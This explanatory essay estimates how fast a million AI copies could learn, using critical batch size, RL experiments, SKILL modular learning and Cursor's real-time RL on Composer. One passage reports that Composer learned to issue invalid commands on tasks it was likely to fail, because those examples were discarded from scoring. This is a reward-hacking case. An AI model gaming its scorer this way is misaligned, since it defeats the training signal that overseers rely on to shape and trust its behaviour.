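Dividing the data into 100 steps cuts the total time from 42 days to about one day, because the company no longer waits an hour for each step. With 1,000 steps per round, training takes longer than with 100, because the machines spend most of their time on steps too noisy to make much progress. Storing experience keeps the batch from wasting it, but the steps still happen one after another. Even if gathering experience took no time at all, 1,000 steps of 10 seconds would take nearly three hours. More copies can't shorten that time, but faster chips and better optimizers can.

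The DiLoCo comparison measured the same tradeoff. With eight times as much text, training for eight times as many steps produced a better model than using either a larger batch or eight replicas, but it took eight times as long.

Stored attempts at a task also go stale as the model's behaviour changes. The tolerable delay in reinforcement learning ranged from under eight updates to about 190, so taking 100 steps on one round of experience might or might not work. Some records, such as correct solutions, could stay useful for longer because the model can still be trained to predict them as text, as in pretraining.

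### Separate runs and separate tasks

Surplus copies can also run whole training experiments side by side. In the DiLoCo scaling study, Charles and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size and outer learning rate on seven sizes of model. The runs within one grid of settings were independent, but the team had to extend a grid whenever the best result lay at its edge. The results let them train the two largest models well without repeating the search at that size. A search like this takes at least as long as a single run, but it finds better settings, which can save steps in later runs. Its returns diminish quickly. If the results of different settings follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 better.

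Dividing the learning by task can save far more time. *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called SKILL. The researchers assembled 102 image-recognition tasks, such as identifying flower species, with 5,033 categories and about 2 million training images in total. Every agent starts with the same network, already trained to recognize everyday photographs, and its more than 20 million weights stay frozen. For each task, an agent trains only a small module, a final layer that turns the network's output into that task's categories. In some versions, it also learns one small adjustment for each neuron.

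The agents then send each other their modules, which take up less than 2 megabytes per task, along with a summary or a few sample images of each task, so every agent ends up with every module. When an agent receives a new image, it works out which task the image belongs to and uses the matching module. Across all 102 tasks, different versions of this method averaged 67% to 72% accuracy. Eight existing methods, in which one agent learns the tasks in sequence, scored between 8% and 56%, mostly because learning new tasks erased what the agent had learned from old ones.

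Ge and colleagues calculated that 51 agents with two tasks each would learn more than 50 times faster than one agent. Their university's engineering school, USC Viterbi, reports a 101.5-fold saving for 102 agents with one task each. These figures come from counting arithmetic operations, with each byte the agents send counted as an assumed number of operations, and not from timing real machines. The paper's calculation also divides the training work equally among the agents. The real tasks differ in size, so the agents would have to wait for the one with the largest task, and the actual saving would be smaller.

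The near-perfect speed-up is still plausible because training the flower module changes nothing that the car module depends on. If task $k$ needs $S_k$ steps, the totals are

$$\text{one agent: } S_1+S_2+\dots+S_T,\qquad \text{one agent per task: } \max(S_1,\dots,S_T)$$

Running 102 tasks of 1,000 steps each in parallel, instead of one after another, cuts the number of sequential steps from 102,000 to 1,000. The critical batch size still limits how many copies can help with any single task, and each task needs its own minimum number of steps. But the number of useful copies rises to roughly the critical batch size times the number of tasks.

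This works only if the tasks are independent. If one skill builds on another, the copies have to learn them in order. SKILL also guarantees independence by freezing the weights that the tasks share, so the agents accumulate modules without improving the underlying network. Patel's more ambitious collective would have all copies train the same weights, so conflicts between tasks could return. SKILL does allow some transfer between tasks. When an agent started a new module for indoor scenes from modules for similar categories, accuracy after three images per category rose from 52% to 71%. With the same number of images, this method made no difference for one of the other pairs of tasks.

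The number of tasks can't grow forever either, because an agent has to pick the right module. After 102 tasks, the better of the two selection methods identified the task correctly 87% of the time. The other method's accuracy fell by about 0.12 percentage points with each added task, and would reach zero at about 800 tasks if that trend continued. Ge and colleagues think 500 tasks are realistic with the current design. Laurent Itti, who led the research, told USC Viterbi that the approach could grow to "thousands or millions of tasks", but that would require a much better way of choosing between modules.

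## How fast a million copies could learn

A collective of a million copies is within reach of today's companies. In October 2025, the research organization Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match on tasks AI can already do. It divided OpenAI's output, which it put at about 19 trillion tokens a day, by two estimates of the tokens in a human working day, one based on how fast people think and the other on how many tokens GPT-5 uses for software tasks. The median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch added that if millions of AI workers learned on the job and shared the results, they would gain knowledge much faster than people do, but it did not estimate how much faster.

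No published work appears to use the critical batch size to estimate how fast a million copies could learn, so the calculations below are original. Their inputs come from published experiments, but the result depends mostly on a number that nobody seems to have measured for ordinary jobs.

### From the trade-off curve to a speed-up

Suppose each of $N$ copies attempts one task, and the company then makes one update from all $N$ recorded attempts, or rollouts. Let $K$ be the critical batch size in rollouts. On the trade-off curve, training takes $S_{\min}(1+K/N)$ updates. A single copy learning alone has a batch of one, so it needs $S_{\min}(1+K)$ updates. Dividing the second number by the first gives the speed-up:

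$$\text{speed-up over one copy}=\frac{1+K}{1+K/N}$$

The speed-up is about $N$ while $N$ is much smaller than $K$, so every copy contributes fully, but it levels off at about $K$ once $N$ is much larger, and adding copies then hardly changes it.

The best available figure for $K$ comes from the Tencent experiment on competition mathematics. Li and colleagues define the critical batch size as the smallest batch they tested that makes at least half as much progress per update as the best one. Their best batch, 32,768 responses, reached the target in six updates, and the smallest batch that reached it in 12 or fewer had 16,384 responses.

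A trade-off curve with $K=16{,}384$ and a minimum of six updates fits most of the experiment well. It predicts 198 updates for a batch of 512 responses and 30 for a batch of 4,096, and the model needed 200 and 30. At the largest batch it predicts nine updates, but the model needed six. The true minimum is therefore probably below six, which would make 16,384 an underestimate of $K$. The table shows the speed-up for this value and two much larger ones.

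| Copies | $K$ = 16,384 | $K$ = 1 million | $K$ = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,200 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 14,100 | 90,900 | 99,000 |
| 1 million | 16,100 | 500,000 | 909,000 |
| 10 million | 16,400 | 909,000 | 5 million |

With $K=16{,}384$, a million copies learn about 16,100 times faster than one copy, which is less than 2% of the million-fold gain that the number of copies might suggest. 100,000 copies learn about 14,100 times faster than one, so having ten times as many copies makes learning only 15% faster. With $K=10$ million, a million copies learn about nine times faster than 100,000 copies.

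The answer therefore depends on the ratio of $K$ to $N$. A million copies is about 60 times the critical batch size in the first case and a tenth of it in the last. Moderate errors in $K$ matter less. If $K$ is 30,000, roughly the noise scale implied by Tencent's gradient measurements, a million copies learn about 29,000 times faster than one copy and 26% faster than 100,000 copies.

### The single copy is an idealization

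On the fitted curve, a copy learning mathematics alone would need about 98,000 updates, each based on one attempt. Nobody has tested this, and there are reasons to doubt that the curve holds for batches this small. GRPO can't learn from one attempt at a time, because a lone attempt always scores exactly the average of its group. McCandlish and colleagues found that some Atari games departed consistently from the curve at very small batch sizes. Language models trained with a constant learning rate and tiny batches can't reach a low loss.

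If a lone copy learns worse than the curve predicts, the true speed-up is larger than 16,100, though only because the comparison is with a copy that learns badly. Comparing two large collectives avoids the problem, because the single copy cancels out. For a collective of $N$ copies and a smaller one of $n$ copies, the advantage is

$$\text{advantage of the larger collective}=\frac{1+K/n}{1+K/N}$$

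The 15% and ninefold figures above come from this formula, and they hold as long as the curve is accurate at 100,000 and a million copies.

### Counting tokens instead of tasks

A company could also treat its copies' output as a continuous stream of text and ask how much of it one update can use. The output speeds of current models give a rough size for the stream. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* listed 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra and 52 for Claude Opus 5 at their highest settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists 104 for Terra, a cheaper model. At 50 tokens a second and one update a minute, a million copies produce

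$$1{,}000{,}000\times 50\times 60 = 3\text{ billion tokens per update}$$

At about 600 billion training tokens, estimates of the pretraining limit range from 8 million tokens per update (the fit by Zhang and colleagues) to 17 million (the plateau Merrill and colleagues measured). Each copy supplies 3,000 tokens a minute, so roughly 3,000 to 6,000 copies would fill the batch in a minute. In the same minute, a million copies would produce about 180 to 375 times as much text as the limit.

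The number of useful copies depends somewhat on how the limit is defined. For Zhang and colleagues' largest model, the original definition gave a limit about 4.4 times as high as their 20% rule did. Raising the 8 million by the same factor would bring the number of useful copies to about 12,000, still only 1.2% of the collective.

The time between updates matters more. Fewer than 100 copies would fill the batch with one update an hour, but it would take 160,000 to 340,000 with one update a second. A company with more copies than it needs to fill the batch can therefore make more of them useful by updating more often, provided its machines can compute the gradients and the copies can load new weights fast enough.

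The units in this estimate don't match exactly, because the model learns differently from pretraining text than from a copy's own output. People wrote the pretraining text, and every token corrects the model's prediction. A copy's own output is a sample from the model's predictions, so training the model to reproduce all of it gives a gradient that averages to zero. The model learns only from the work's score. A half-hour task at 50 tokens a second produces 90,000 tokens and might get a single score.

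If every task takes half an hour, a million copies finish about 33,000 tasks a minute. This is only about twice the Tencent value of $K$, whereas the same stream was at least 180 times the pretraining limit. The Tencent experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning can use far more tokens per update than pretraining can. The team chose its problems using responses of up to about 16,000 tokens. If the training responses were that long, a batch of 16,384 would contain about 260 million tokens, at least 15 times the pretraining limit.

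The stream also leaves out what the copies read. Customers' replies, error messages and search results come from outside the model, so the model can learn from them as it does from pretraining text. A copy that reads ten times as much as it writes would supply ten times as much of this text as its output speed implies. The pretraining limit is probably a better guide to the value of this text than to that of the copies' own writing.

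### Time that extra copies can't save

A company cares how many days learning takes, and the speed-up formula gives only the number of updates. Suppose each task takes eight hours and each update happens only after its tasks finish. A skill that needs 15 updates then takes five days to learn, whether the company runs 10,000 copies or 10 million. In that time, a million copies do 120 million hours of work, or about 60,000 years of full-time human employment.

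The speed-up over a single copy can still be very large, because the single copy also has to wait for its tasks. If eight-hour tasks followed the same curve as Tencent's mathematics problems, one copy would need 98,000 tasks, or about 90 years. A million copies would need slightly more than six updates, or about two days, and no number of copies could finish in less than 48 hours.

One way around the wait is to overlap the work. A million copies could work in four waves of 250,000, each starting two hours after the last. The company could then make an update every two hours, although the weights would have changed about three times since each copy began its task. In general, if a task takes $d$ hours and the company runs $s$ waves, $S$ updates take

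$$d+(S-1)\,\frac{d}{s}\ \text{ hours}$$

For 1,000 updates on eight-hour tasks, running four overlapping waves cuts the time from 333 days to about 84. The smaller batches slow learning very little, since 250,000 rollouts is still 15 times the Tencent value of $K$. Overlapping waves are therefore a good use for surplus copies, but stale experience limits the number of waves.

Some results take far longer than the work itself. The copies might write a sales campaign in minutes, but if it takes four weeks to show whether it worked, 15 updates take 60 weeks, or 18 weeks with four waves started a week apart. More copies would not make customers decide sooner. The company can use earlier signs of success, such as replies to an email, but these are less reliable than sales.

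### A system that already learns from its users

Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, already runs a loop of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into scores, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. In a test against the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

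At 50 tokens a second, a million copies would generate billions of tokens within a minute or two. Cursor could fill its batch almost at once, but it would still have to wait for user reactions, compute the update, run the tests and release the new version. At five hours a cycle and one update per cycle, it can make about 1,750 updates a year, so a skill that needs 1,000 updates would take about seven months.

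Jackson and colleagues keep the five-hour cycle partly so that the training data come from the current weights or nearly current ones. They report that even fresh data give a noisy signal that "requires large batches to see progress", which suggests that $K$ is large for their task, though they don't publish a figure. They expect the trade-off to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users currently react within about an hour of an edit, but they may return to a longer task only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges finished work. Clearer feedback would lower $K$, so fewer copies would be useful, and each update would take longer.

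Composer also found flaws in the scoring. At first the company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. More copies can't average out this error, because every copy is scored by the same rule. A larger collective would estimate the gradient more accurately but still learn the wrong behavior.

### Computing the update

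Each update also takes computing time. On Tencent's fixed set of machines, an update took about 101 seconds with 1,024 responses and 209 seconds with 2,048. At that rate, an update on a million responses would take more than 27 hours. Finishing it in a minute would require about 1,600 times as many machines. A company that adds copies without adding machines to train on their work could learn more slowly.

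Even with unlimited machines, chips need time to exchange results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds for a network with 120 layers, if the chips have to communicate four times per layer and each message takes 9 microseconds. This delay is negligible for a skill that needs 1,000 steps. But Epoch calculates that it would limit a three-month pretraining run with batches of 4 million tokens to about 400 trillion weights, because training a model of that size would take 2 billion steps. Epoch considers larger batches the most plausible way past this limit, which would make the critical batch size the main obstacle.

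A company with too many copies can also run fewer per chip, since a chip that generates fewer responses at once usually finishes each one sooner. In Tencent's PPO experiment, the same machines collected 1,024 responses in 68 seconds and 256 responses in 39 seconds, so cutting the batch to a quarter saved 43% of the collection time. If a million copies could get the same speedup by cutting their batch to a quarter on a task with $K=16{,}384$, they would need about 5% more updates, but each round of experience would take 43% less time. The speedup would be different on other hardware, and it applies only to time the copies spend generating text, not to time spent waiting for a customer or a laboratory result.

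Copies might also learn without changing the weights, for example by writing notes that the others read. A useful note could reach a million copies within seconds. So far, models seem to be poor at this kind of learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports little evidence that models learn from earlier games when they repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Until that changes, copies will have to rely mainly on weight updates to gain lasting skills.

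### Whether harder jobs can use more copies

The Tencent problems are short, and a program can check their answers. Many jobs are longer, and success on them is rarer and harder to judge. McCandlish and colleagues expected these differences to raise the critical batch size, and OpenAI argued in 2018 that larger batches would therefore remove "one potential limit to further growth of AI systems".

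A simple model of a long job shows why this is plausible. Suppose copies succeed at a job half the time, and the only score is success or failure. Somewhere in the job, a copy has to choose between two options. It picks each with equal probability, and the better one raises the chance of success by $\delta$ (delta) compared with the other. If one weight sets the odds of this choice, its true gradient is $\delta/4$, while the gradient from a single job has a variance of about $1/16$. The noise scale is therefore

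$$B_{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{1/16}{\delta^2/16}=\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ \text{ jobs}$$

The noise scale is about 100 jobs if the choice changes the chance of success by 10 percentage points, 10,000 if by 1 point, and a million if by a tenth of a point. Many decisions in a day-long job probably have effects that small, because so much else influences the outcome. Adding more decisions like this one, each with its own weight, increases the noise and the squared gradient by the same factor, so the noise scale stays the same.

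Rare success has a similar effect. Suppose the better option makes success 25% more likely than average and the worse option makes it 25% less likely. The noise scale is then about 16 jobs if half of all attempts succeed, and about 16,000 if one in 1,000 does.

Cursor has run into the problem of long jobs in practice. When it released a later model, Composer 2.5, it reported that credit assignment (working out which actions earned the reward) is becoming harder as attempts grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It responded with a training method that adds written feedback on particular parts of an attempt.

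This remedy also weakens the case for very large collectives. Feedback on a single decision lowers the noise scale because it removes the noise from the rest of the job. In the simple model, if a reviewer could immediately pick the better option 90% of the time, the choice would change the score by 80 percentage points and the noise scale would be about one job. Better feedback makes each copy's experience more valuable, but fewer copies are then enough to fill a batch. Labs have a strong incentive to improve feedback because it saves computing, so $K$ may rise less with difficulty than the simple model implies.

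There is some experimental evidence that $K$ rises with difficulty, but it is limited, as the disagreement between the OpenAI and Google studies showed. In the OpenAI study, the noise scale for ImageNet was between 2,000 and 100,000 images in the main phase of training, then rose to hundreds of thousands or even millions in the final fine-tuning phase. This suggests that a collective refining a skill it already has can use more copies than one learning the basics.

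Dota 2's noise scale of 24 million frames is weaker evidence for a high limit than it may seem. If each frame is one decision, the agent made about 20,000 of them in a 45-minute game, so 24 million frames is only about 1,200 complete games. The actual batches were more varied than 1,200 whole games would be, because they contained short pieces of many more games, and the agent's frequent rewards reduced the noise. Even so, the result for Dota 2, the hardest task in OpenAI's study, doesn't show that a million complete attempts per update would be useful.

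Other evidence suggests a low ceiling, including the plateau Merrill and colleagues found in pretraining and the limit of about 2,048 responses in Tencent's PPO experiment. Neither result covers tasks that take hours. For such tasks, $K$ is probably larger than 16,384 when the only feedback is success or failure at the end, but no experiment yet supports a figure as high as 10 million.

### What a larger collective gains over a smaller one

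If $K$ is about 16,384, a rival with 100,000 copies needs only 60 weeks to learn what a company with a million copies learns in a year. The larger company also uses about nine times as much experience to reach the same skill. Faster tasks, better feedback and better optimizers then matter more than extra copies. An optimizer that cut the minimum number of updates by a third would let the rival overtake the larger company.

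If $K$ is 10 million, the rival needs about nine years to match one year of the larger company's learning, and the larger company uses only 9% more experience to learn the same amount. The lead could also grow, because a better model might attract more customers. Their work would give the company more copies and more experience, and each of those copies would still speed up learning. If $K$ is low, this feedback loop is weaker because the experience from new customers barely improves the next update.

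These two cases assume that both companies use their copies for one batch per round on one skill. The table gives the advantage of a million copies over 100,000 when that assumption changes.

| Situation | Speed advantage of the larger collective |
|---|---|
| $K$ = 16,384, one skill, one wave | 1.15 times |
| $K$ = 16,384, one skill, four waves | 1.6 times |
| $K$ = 16,384, 100 separate skills | 6.6 times |
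| $K$ = 10 million, independent experience | 9.2 times |
| $K$ = 10 million, 0.001% of the variance shared | 1.8 times |

Running four waves raises the larger company's advantage because each update gets only a quarter of the copies. The smaller company then has 25,000 rollouts per update, which is close to $K$, while the larger company still has far more than it needs. The smaller company could run fewer waves, but then its updates would come less often.

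The larger company has a much bigger advantage when the copies are divided among separate skills. With 100 skills to learn, it has 10,000 copies for each skill and the rival has 1,000, so both are below $K$ and most of the extra copies are useful. The saturation at $K=16{,}384$ therefore mainly limits how fast a collective can learn one thing. A rival could still match the larger company in a few chosen fields by concentrating its copies there, but it would fall behind in most fields if the larger company set out to learn every job in the economy, as Patel imagines. This assumes that the skills are independent enough to train separately.

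Shared errors, by contrast, reduce the larger company's advantage. Suppose that 0.001% of the variance in the copies' gradients is common to every copy in a round, perhaps because they all work in the same week and use the same version of the weights. Averaging can't remove this part, so a million copies reduce noise only as much as about 91,000 independent ones would, and 100,000 copies only as much as 50,000. The larger company's advantage falls from ninefold to less than twofold. Large collectives whose copies do similar work probably share far more of their variance than this. A company with a million copies therefore gains most from its size if it spreads them over different customers, places and kinds of work.

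A larger collective also has a better chance of finding rare solutions. If a solution turns up once in 200,000 attempts, 100,000 copies have a 39% chance of finding it in one round, and a million copies have a 99% chance. The smaller group would need about ten rounds to reach the same odds. With eight-hour tasks, the larger company would typically find the solution within a working day and the smaller one within about two days. The smaller company might not need to search at all if the solution becomes public once its rival starts using it.
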